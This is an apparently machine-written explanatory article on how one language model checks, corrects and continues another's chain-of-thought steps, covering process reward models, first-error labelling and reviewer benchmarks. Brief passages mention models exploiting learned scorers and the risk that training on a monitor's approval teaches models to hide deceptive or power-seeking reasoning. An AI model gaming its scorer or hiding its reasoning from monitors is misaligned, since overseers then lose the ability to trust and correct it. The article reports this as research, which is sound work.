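# AI review of chain-of-thought reasoning: how one model checks, corrects and continues another model's steps

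## The worker, the reviewer and the training set

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out, step by step, before it answers. Models do better on hard problems when they write these steps first, and another model can also read them. In AI review of chain-of-thought reasoning, one model (the reviewer) checks the steps that another model (the worker) has written. The reviewer may also rewrite a wrong step and continue the reasoning from there. The reviewer can be the same model as the worker, prompted for a second role. A trace is the whole written chain for one problem, including the final answer.

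The quality of traces matters in practice because developers train models on them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STaR, an early method from 2022, in which a model generated traces and was then fine-tuned on those that ended in the right answer. This was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. The traces can also come from a larger "teacher" model, and the training is then a form of distillation. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on a strong teacher's traces is enough to give smaller models competitive reasoning ability without reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs that a scorer rates highly.

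A student model trained on a teacher's traces learns more than the answers. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list how the teacher breaks down a problem, expresses uncertainty, formats its text and when it stops. Plain fine-tuning doesn't distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. The student learns to write both, so they have to be sorted before training.

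### A worked example

Take the problem: how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6? Suppose the worker writes this trace.

| Step | What the worker writes | Status, given the steps before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 25 multiples of 4. | Right |
| 2 | There are 16 multiples of 6. | Right |
| 3 | Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24, so there are 4. | Wrong |
| 4 | 25 + 16 - 4 = 37. | Right |

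The worker's plan to add the two counts and then subtract the numbers that appear in both is fine. But the worker multiplied 4 by 6, and the smallest number divisible by both is 12. There are 8 multiples of 12 up to 100, so the answer is 25 + 16 - 8 = 33.

The wrong answer, 37, appears in step 4, but that step follows correctly from step 3's false count of 4 numbers in the overlap. A reviewer who rewrites only step 4 has no good way to fix the trace, because the false count remains in step 3. Once step 3 is corrected, step 4 needs only a new subtraction. The reviewer should therefore look for the first error, which is the earliest step that is wrong given the steps before it.

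Papers label step 4 differently. The reviewer's instructions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step checking in advanced mathematics, count any step that rests on an earlier error as incorrect, so step 4 would fail too. Step 3 is the first error under both conventions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give another reason for targeting the first error in their own labels: deciding which step was *most responsible* for the final answer requires a further, less reliable judgement about cause and effect.

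### Why a right answer is not enough

The check that takes the least work compares the final answer with a known one. It would catch the 37. But if the worker makes a second mistake after step 3, and reasons that the 4 overlapping numbers must be subtracted twice because they are in both lists, it gets 25 + 16 - 8 = 33. This answer is correct, although the trace contains two false claims that cancel out. A student that learned this method would get the count for the integers from 1 to 20 wrong, giving 8 instead of 7.

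How often does this happen with real models? Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 contained an error somewhere in the reasoning. That is about one in six, under a definition that covers any false claim, however little hangs on it. Puduppully and colleagues found a higher rate in a more artificial setting. They trained very small models on synthetic arithmetic problems where a program can check each step, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had clean syntax and clean arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. (Answers in that setting are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a lucky hit is easier than it would be in physics.)

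A model can also reach the correct answer through flawed steps without its errors cancelling out. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether each reasoning step is faithful to a supplied text, has examples of two ways this happens. In one, the model ignores the text and uses memorised information that happens to be true. In the other, it makes an error, partly detects it and recovers, leaving the bad steps in the trace. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

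Many tasks have no short answer to compare. Mathematical proofs are the standard case, which is why *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model specifically to check them. Legal reasoning is another case. A different work also called *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian statutes, uses string matching to confirm that the quotations in an answer are real, but string matching cannot show whether the argument built on them is sound. To check the argument, *GRACE* uses a language model, GLM-5.2, on a sample of the answers. The model has to work through the statute on its own before it reads the answer's conclusion, and it must name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks.

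Even where an answer key exists, it can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically meaningless. An answer check is also wasteful because it would discard the whole example trace, including two good steps and a good plan.

### What the reviewer returns, and where it goes

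A reviewer can return a verdict, a correction or a continuation. In the example, a verdict is "the first error is in step 3". A correction is the text that replaces the wrong step, here "numbers divisible by both are multiples of 12, so there are 8". A continuation is the new reasoning after that step, ending in a new final answer, here 25 + 16 - 8 = 33. Steps 1 and 2 are kept and form the prefix.

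The developer can then filter the traces, keeping only those that pass. Another option is to repair a trace, replacing the original in the training set with the corrected and continued version. The developer can also turn the verdict into a score, which can rank competing traces or serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained to score each step is called a process reward model.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA training run for olympiad mathematics that has most of these parts. The worker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote several proofs for each of 15,879 hard problems, and a verifier graded each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Problems without a fully solved proof went through up to three more rounds, in which the model received its earlier attempts and the verifier's feedback. It then revised the whole proof rather than resuming from a marked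 step as in the example. Another layer of review checked whether the verdicts were reliable. After filtering, 414,890 examples remained for training the student, and about 70% of them were reviews or reviews of reviews.

Moshkov and colleagues caution that "accepted" in their competition system means only that a proof received full marks in all 16 model judgements, and that the proof may still be incorrect.

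### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the reviewer passes a wrong step or trace, such as "multiples of 24". A false alarm occurs when the reviewer flags something correct, for instance by claiming that 100/6 in step 2 is 16.67 and should round up to 17.

False acceptances put bad reasoning into the training set. False alarms are mostly a milder problem when the reviewer only filters, because all that is lost is a trace. When the reviewer also corrects, a false alarm can introduce an error into a correct trace. For example, the reviewer might change the 16 to a 17, which would make everything after it off by one.

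A reviewer can also detect that a trace contains an error but misidentify which step it is in. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a separate category, inaccurate step identification. A reviewer that flags step 4 of the example makes both mistakes at once, accepting a wrong step and flagging a right one, although its verdict on the trace as a whole is correct.

The word "positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. When Shao and colleagues complain of models with high false-positive rates, they mean models that declare bad proofs valid. Yeadon and colleagues use "positive" for a trace with an error in it, so their false positives are sound traces that the reviewer flagged.

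### Where the practice comes from

Step-by-step checking began with human readers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising the final answer with supervising each step on grade-school problems. Their annotators saw a solution known to be right and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The two approaches had similar rates of wrong final answers, but differed in how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning. They report that when reinforcement learning rewarded final answers directly, the lowest rate of correct solutions containing a wrong step was 12.4%, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. These numbers are rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must agree on the error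 and 22.8% if one is enough.

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps from 75,000 solutions, and deliberately stopped supervising each solution at its first wrong step. They used the labels to train a process reward model, then had it pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. Its pick had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers alone. Lightman and colleagues point out that the two training sets were not comparable, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller controlled experiment.

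Human step labels are expensive, and later researchers have often tried to do without them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes pipelines that replace the annotator with formal proof tools, program execution or automated search for the first error. It also describes mixed pipelines that involve a person only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

Model-written criticism began separately, as an aid to human raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. The same models learned to write a new answer in response to a critique, an early form of correction. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that CriticGPT, a critic for computer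 code, caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. However, it raised false alarms by reporting bugs that did not exist, though people working with the critic did this less often than the critic alone.

AI safety researchers had a different worry, that models might deceive people or seek power. A 2022 proposal was to make language models think out loud and to read the reasoning for signs of either before anyone acted on the output. This works only if the written reasoning actually produces the answer. Researchers now use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader of a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing and why. The 2022 proposal included a warning that training a model on a reader's approval could teach it to hide its reasoning.

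### Who reviews training traces now

Judging by the laboratories' own reports, other models review most of the reasoning traces used to train a model, and the reviewer is often the model that wrote them. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning for the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models and then rated it on a five-point scale for accuracy, fluency and other qualities. NVIDIA used a language model as judge to filter some of the training data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). At DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues first had mathematicians grade proofs, but an automatic pipeline had entirely replaced them by the last two rounds of training.

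Other developers check much less. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a filter for reasoning traces that removes bad formatting, heavy repetition and unwanted switches of language. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a rule-based program checks OpenR1-Math-220k, an open collection of mathematical traces, and a Llama model checks the 12% of samples that the rules cannot settle. These reports more often describe grading a whole trace than searching for the first wrong step. DeepSeek tried step-level scoring while developing its R1 reasoning model and gave it up. Its reasons, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), included the tendency of models to exploit a learned scorer. Two more basic reasons were that it is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

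## How the reviewer finds the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the reviewer must give the index of the earliest wrong step, or -1 if every step is right. Counting starts at 0, so the correct response to the example about multiples of 4 and 6 would be 2, the third step. Someone has to divide each solution into steps before a reviewer can name one.

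### Cutting the trace into steps

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, notes that researchers have not agreed on what a reasoning step is. Most split the trace at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as the accepted default but adds that there is little direct evidence for it.

Splitting a chain of thought at blank lines often puts the step boundaries in the wrong place. Many models put a blank line before and after each displayed equation, so "for the second term, we have:" becomes one step and the equation becomes the next, which leaves the reviewer nothing to check in the first. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on training reviewers, shows a trace split this way. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, a system built at Amazon, add that a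 blank line can split a piece of code or a list of cases, and that some models use few blank lines. They split only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so "we have:" stays in the same step as its equation. They treat this rule as a stopgap until someone builds a dedicated segmentation model.

A general language model could find more sensible boundaries, but it has to copy out the trace as it marks them and may change the text in the process. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B divide their solutions into new steps, it altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of them. Qwen3-32B altered under 1% for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning. Both teams dropped any solution whose final answer had changed, but this check misses edits to intermediate steps that don't affect the answer. Such edits do little harm in a benchmark,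 because the labels describe the edited text. They matter more if a developer reviews the edited trace and then trains on the original, because the review may not apply to the original text.

It is safer to compare the whole text. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly. Xiong and colleagues had a model segment each solution eight times and kept only the versions that passed this test. They then fine-tuned the worker on the results, so that it marked its own steps as it wrote. For a worker with 1.5 billion parameters, the average solution went from 9.6 steps to 6.0, with almost no change in how many problems it solved. Reviewers trained by reinforcement learning on these longer steps scored 36.2 on ProcessBench, against 31.0 with blank-line steps. Simple classifiers gained nothing. (The score is the harmonic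 mean of the accuracy on flawed traces and the accuracy on sound ones, so a reviewer that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero.)

Longer steps can make an error harder to locate. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, reports the best results with chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The whole multiples example would fit into one such chunk, so a reviewer's verdict on the chunk would show only that there is an error somewhere in the example.

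Step length also affects per-step error rates. Wang and colleagues ran their reviewers over 1,920 competition-mathematics traces, which their rule had cut into 295,453 steps averaging 85 tokens. The reviewers flagged 8,711 steps, or 2.9%, and Wang and colleagues warn that such rates depend on how the traces are cut. In the multiples example, suppose a finer cut splits step 3 into "numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24" and "so there are 4". The rate falls from one step in four to one in five if only the false claim counts as an error, but rises from two in four to three in five if every step that rests on it counts too. Per-step rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers cut steps and treat inherited errors the same way.

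### What the reviewer reads and returns

The reviewer in Wang and colleagues' system reads the problem, the trace with a numbered marker before each step, and the final response. It returns a list of defects in a fixed format that a program can read. A good entry for the multiples example would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Steps | 3, 4 |
| What went wrong | Step 3 treats every number divisible by both 4 and 6 as a multiple of 24, but 12 is divisible by both. Step 4 subtracts the resulting count. |
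| Severity | Fatal |
| Evidence | Step 3: "Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24" |
| Correct value | Multiples of 12, of which there are 8 |

Step 4 is on the list because the prompt counts inherited errors. A program looking for the first error would therefore take the lowest number. The severity scale, designed with training in mind, runs from neutral through minor and major to fatal. "Fatal" means that the trace teaches a false general rule, which a student model could apply to other problems. Multiplying 4 by 6 to find their common multiples is such a rule. A slip in adding 25 and 16 would only be "major".

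To limit vague criticism, the prompt also requires the reviewer to rate each of its points from 1 to 5 for specificity and drop any below 4. A complaint that the trace "applies formulas incorrectly" fails because it would fit many other problems.

The quoted evidence lets both a program and a person check the reviewer's verdict. The program can search the cited step for the quoted words, and if they aren't there, the reviewer has misread the trace or invented the quotation. The person can then judge the claim from the quotation and the description, without reading the full trace (traces in the competition-mathematics set averaged 13,025 tokens). But a genuine quotation proves only that the worker wrote those words, since a reviewer can quote "There are 16 multiples of 6" accurately and still be wrong to object to it.

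Wang and colleagues calculate their benchmark scores from the step numbers alone, and they say they have not validated the descriptions, quotations or severity ratings. The extra fields did not reduce accuracy much. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on Hard2Verify, against 85.3 with that benchmark's simpler prompt, a difference within the sampling error.

### Scoring models and human labels

A process reward model does not write any of this. It reads the problem $x$ and the trace up to step $t$, and returns a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In the basic version, as the survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues sets it out, each training step has a label $y_t$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training reduces the loss

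$$-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t).$$

Training pushes the score towards 1 on right steps and towards 0 on wrong ones. The first step to score below a chosen threshold is the model's candidate for the first error. Scoring takes little compute, but a score of 0.2 on step 3 doesn't explain what might be wrong with it, so a reader has to redo the work to check the score.

People can provide the labels, but this is slow on hard problems. For ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. The annotators still hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team eventually gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each trace, and a fourth and fifth joined if needed, until three agreed on the location of the first error. The team discarded the roughly 30% of traces on which no three agreed. In the hardest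 subset, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed traces the team kept.

### Labels from sampled continuations

The usual way to avoid human labels is to let the worker finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it gets the known answer. If $M$ continuations start from the end of step $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j,$$

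where $r_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. Xiong and colleagues use $M = 16$.

Made-up counts for steps 2 and 3 of the example show how the estimate changes. After step 2, the worker has two correct totals and still has to find the overlap. If 12 of 16 continuations reach 33, then $\hat{Q}_2 = 12/16 = 0.75$. Step 3 wrongly counts the overlap as 4. Most continuations from there subtract 4 and get 37. If two of the 16 correct the mistake and reach 33, then $\hat{Q}_3 = 2/16 = 0.125$.

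A common rule for turning these numbers into labels marks a step as right if any continuation from it succeeds. Step 3 passes because two of its continuations did. The first step marked wrong is step 4, where the trace commits to 37 and $\hat{Q}_4$ is 0, so the label falls one step after the actual error. A relative rule compares each step's value with the previous step's and marks the step wrong if the ratio is too low. Here $\hat{Q}_3/\hat{Q}_2$ is about 0.17, well below the cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.8 that Xiong and colleagues chose for their two model sizes, so step 3 is correctly marked wrong. In their experiments, the relative rule raised the ProcessBench score of the larger written-critique reviewer from 53.8 to 60.5 but lowered the scores of the plain classifiers.

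Both rules produce noisy labels. With 16 samples and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a harmless step can look like a damaging one. If the worker can recover from its own mistakes, its continuations still succeed after a wrong step, and the count misses the error. A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the hardest olympiad set. The method is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where human labels are also most expensive. It can label proofs only if there is some way other than checking a final answer to judge whether a continuation succeeded.

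Labelling steps by sampling continuations also takes a lot of computing. Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 chips to label solutions to 40,000 problems, using a fairly small worker model of 7 billion parameters. The survey credits OmegaPRM with a faster method, which is to find the first error by binary search. If continuations from the middle of the trace still succeed, the error is probably in the second half, and the search continues there. Finding the first error among 150 steps then takes about 8 rounds of sampling instead of 150, provided that the success rate drops sharply after that error.

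### Reviewers that write a critique

A reviewer can also reason in words before it gives a verdict. The simplest version is a general language model with a suitable prompt, as in Reasoning Jury. Developers can also train a model for the task. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier was trained by reinforcement learning on experts' scores. Xiong and colleagues trained their reviewer on labels from sampled continuations instead. Their reviewer reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

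One experiment separated the effect of the written analysis from that of the training method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier fine-tuned on the labels scored 35.7 on ProcessBench. Reinforcement learning without any written analysis raised this to 47.9, and adding the analysis raised it to 60.5. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the analysis raised the score only from 34.3 to 36.2, presumably because a weaker model has less reasoning ability to use in the critique.

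The mix of labels mattered just as much. Under the "any success" rule, 70% of the smaller worker's steps were labelled "right", and a reviewer can earn a good reward on such data by approving nearly everything, including wrong steps. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of right and wrong steps. Without this balancing, the larger model passed 95.5% of sound grade-school traces but located the error in only 42.5% of flawed ones, even though the relative rule had produced a milder imbalance. With balancing, it passed 80.0% of sound traces and located the error in 66.5% of flawed ones.

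Written critiques take more compute than scores because the reviewer may write more text about a step than the step contains. They can also sound reasonable and be wrong. StepWiser rewards the reviewer only for its verdict, so a reviewer that rejects step 3 for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that spots the 12, just as a worker judged only by its final answer can get credit for bad reasoning.

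### Translating the steps into a formal language

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that programs do arithmetic more reliably than language models do. The system needs no training. A language model rewrites the trace in a small formal language, labeling each step as an assumption, calculation, deduction or conclusion and listing the earlier facts it uses. A program then checks that each step uses only what the trace has already established, reruns the calculations, and tests any constraints from the problem that have a mathematical form. Another model judges whether each deduction in ordinary language follows from its premises.

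In the multiples example, the program would confirm that 25 + 16 - 4 is 37 and that there are 4 multiples of 24 up to 100. The mistake is the claim that numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are multiples of 24. That claim is a deduction, so catching the mistake would still depend on a language model's judgement.

The share of checking that is mechanical varies widely by subject. Zhong and colleagues report that the program handled 80.7% of checks on calculation steps in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only 10.8% of checks on constraints. On CLUTRR, a set of family-relationship puzzles, the figures were 2.8% and 0.8%.

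A translator that has read a trace may leave out a condition that the trace violates, which lets the faulty trace pass. VeryTrace guards against this by having a model extract the facts and constraints from the problem before any model translates the trace. With this separation, the full system, which also asks the worker to repair rejected traces, solved 90.0% of the AIME problems instead of 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The gain was larger on robot planning, but results on the family puzzles were slightly worse.

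The separation is also incomplete, because the translation prompt includes an instruction to add any further assumptions found in the trace. If the translator recorded "numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24" as an assumption, the deduction from it would be valid, and only the check on assumptions could catch the error.

Tested alone on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace had a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false alarm rate of 11.4%. The computation it needs grows with the number of steps, which is a problem for traces with hundreds of them. Formal tools can also help indirectly. The survey describes FOVER, which uses them to produce accurate step labels for training an ordinary process reward model.

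### A formal model of the task

All of these reviewers are attempts at the same function, which Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, define precisely. A verifier $h$ takes a problem $x$ and a prefix of steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_\ell$. It should output YES if the last step is valid given the problem and the earlier steps, and NO if it isn't. To review a whole trace, one runs $h$ on every prefix in turn and reports the first NO:

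$$\min\{\ell : h(x, \tau_{1:\ell}) = \text{NO}\}.$$

If the verifier outputs YES for every step, it accepts the trace. In the multiples example, a correct verifier outputs YES, YES, NO and reports step 3 as the first error. Its output on step 4 doesn't matter, because the definition allows any output after the first error.

The paper calls it a soundness mistake, or false acceptance, when the reviewer names a step that is too late or names none. It calls it a completeness mistake, or false alarm, when the reviewer names a step that is too early. If step 3 is the first wrong step, flagging step 4 is only a soundness mistake, and flagging step 2 is a completeness mistake.

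Balcan and colleagues then ask how many mistakes a verifier must make while it learns. It sees one trace after another, names a step each time, and then finds out the true location of the first error. The results rest on three assumptions:

- Someone can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone.
- The set $H$ of candidate verifiers contains one that is always right.
- An expert reveals the true first error after every guess.

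Suppose $H$ has 1,024 candidates. If the learner goes with the majority of the candidates that are still consistent with the evidence, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects. Each false alarm may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case it makes $|H| - 1$, or 1,023, mistakes. Allowing one soundness mistake, which means accepting one wrong step, reduces the total for that same worst case to one. In general, if $k$ soundness mistakes are allowed, the total grows no faster than about $|H|^{1/(k+1)}$. The paper also defines the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which gives the exact best total for any set of candidates and any limit on soundness mistakes, as long as the learner doesn't randomise.

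A second result explains the title. A worker that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step trace correctly about once in a thousand attempts. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the worker may try each one up to ten times, the success rate rises to about 99%. With a learned verifier, the combined system sometimes returns "I don't know", but the verifier's soundness errors bound its rate of wrong traces. For this to work, a right step must also make progress towards the answer. Otherwise a worker could add true but useless statements forever and pass every check.

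Recordings of a perfect verifier contain no false alarms, so a verifier trained only on them gets no examples of what the worker does after one. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which rejecting a correct step leads the worker to propose a particular wrong step that almost never appears in the recordings. In this case, a verifier trained on recordings must either raise false alarms at a constant rate or accept far more wrong steps than one trained on its own interactions with the worker.

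Such training needs an expert who can locate the first error in whatever the worker writes next. Even with reference solutions, the ProcessBench annotators could not agree on about 30% of traces. For problems that have only a few correct traces, Balcan and colleagues propose that a program can replace the expert. If a developer has collected all the correct traces in advance, the program can check whether each new prefix matches the beginning of one.

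## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

Balcan and colleagues assume that one of the candidate verifiers is always right. Researchers test how close real reviewers come to this by comparing their verdicts with human labels for the same steps. *Hard2Verify* does this for competition mathematics. A team at Salesforce had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Annotators who could see the official solutions spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

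Another benchmark, DeltaBench, covers more subjects. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,236 traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, collected from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The average trace has 4,418 tokens, about twice the length of a Hard2Verify solution. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, and annotators marked the sections that contained an error and those that did not help to reach the answer. The team used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors, so DeltaBench can't show how often such models make errors.

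The main score on Hard2Verify is balanced F1. If $p$ is the share of right steps that the reviewer passes, and $f$ is the share of wrong steps that it flags (its recall), then

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2pf}{p+f}.$$

This is the ProcessBench formula applied to single steps. A reviewer that flags half of all steps at random scores 50.

### Scores of single reviewers

Wang and colleagues tested each model alone on Hard2Verify before combining them. The last column shows precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that fall on steps the annotators marked wrong.

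| Reviewer | Balanced F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 62.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 56.5 | 80.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 | 55.5 | 84.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.4 | 50.3 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.3 | 34.7 | 92.2 |

The top two models came out in February and March 2026, and newer ones may do better. The balanced F1 scores are based on only 200 solutions, so they have margins of error of roughly 3 to 7 points.

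The reviewers differ much more in recall than in precision. Opus 4.6 misses 37.5% of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 misses only 17.2%, but it flags about 15% of the right steps, against 10% for Opus. Gemma 4 is nearly always right when it flags a step, but it misses about two wrong steps in three. Older models can miss even more. GPT-4.1's scores in the original *Hard2Verify* experiments imply that it passed 98% of the right steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. A developer who switches to a cheaper reviewer should therefore expect it to let more bad reasoning into the training set, rather than discard more good traces. Pooling several reviewers catches many of the errors that a single reviewer misses.

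The precision figures don't carry over to other data, because they depend on the share of steps that are wrong. If GPT-5.4 kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on 1,000 steps of which only 5% were wrong, it would flag about 41 of the 50 wrong steps and about 143 of the 950 right ones. Fewer than one flag in four would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for easier problems with short steps. The reviewers that Wang and colleagues ran on 1,920 competition traces flagged only 2.9% of all steps, so their false-alarm rate was probably well below 15%.

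These scores also give credit for every wrong step a reviewer flags, and finding the first one is harder. In the original experiments, GPT-5 scored 85.8 on labelling all steps but 69.7 on naming the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 and 52.5. One likely reason is that an early mistake makes many later steps wrong too, so a reviewer can score well by flagging those later steps even if it misses the first error. In the multiples example, a reviewer that passes step 3 and flags step 4 has found half of the wrong steps but missed the first error.

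The way of asking also affects scores. When the Salesforce team took the first error from a full list of step labels, instead of asking for it directly, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning helped all three models the team tried it on. On labelling steps, gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Its 65.4 in the table comes from Wang and colleagues' more demanding prompt, which seems to work less well for it. Process reward models did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 here, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench.

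### Why scores on DeltaBench are lower

Wang and colleagues report balanced F1 scores on DeltaBench of 61.8 for GPT-5.4 and 58.4 for Opus 4.6, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing. GPT-5.4's precision was 17.1%, so about five in six of its flags fell on sections that the annotators had not marked.

Part of this is a real weakness with long traces. He et al. found that models prompted as reviewers scored markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models had steadier scores because they score one section at a time, but their scores were lower overall.

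The rest has more to do with what counts as an error. The published rates imply that only about 11% of the sections carry a bad label, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. DeltaBench's own scoring method also discards flags that come after the last annotated section. Under that rule, GPT-5.4's ordinary F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, pooled over all traces) rises from 26.9 to 46.2. Many of its apparent false alarms therefore came late in the trace, and some may be inherited errors, which Wang and colleagues instruct reviewers in their prompt to report. A bad label can also mean that a section was correct but useless, and a reviewer looking only for mistakes loses recall by not flagging it. The DeltaBench scores are better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many mistakes a reviewer would miss.

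### Missing premises and bad plans

Reviewers are best at spotting errors that are visible in the text. He et al. sorted the mistakes in DeltaBench by type and found that most models recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

An omission is even harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to find. Suppose the worker in the multiples example had written only that there are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so the answer is 41. Both counts and the addition are right, but the answer is wrong because the worker assumed, without saying so, that no number is a multiple of both.

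Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which errors models catch by planting errors in moral reasoning. Each item was an image with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step moral judgement of it. The researchers took chains that annotators had checked and either removed a key premise, negated an earlier claim or added a detail that was not in the image or text. They then asked six models whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of the negated claims and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the missing premises.

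Repeating the review does not reliably catch more errors. When the model reviewed 50 chains of each error type five times each, it found the contradictions every time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five calls. In a further comparison, a better prompt made much more difference.

| Prompt | False alarms on sound chains | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
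| Asks whether there is any error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also asks for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types for the reviewer raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without more false alarms. Telling it more forcefully to look for omissions caught a few more, but the reviewer then rejected half of the sound chains and became worse at catching the other two kinds of error. Almost any argument leaves something unsaid, so a reviewer told to look for gaps will find them. Park and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, because choosing the best prompt depends on already suspecting the right kind of error.

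It's unclear how far these percentages apply to mathematics, but examples from *Hard2Verify* show the same weakness. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B passed both steps, though human annotators rejected them. Requiring reviewers to quote the faulty words, as Reasoning Jury does, might make such errors even harder to report, since a missing case has no words to quote.

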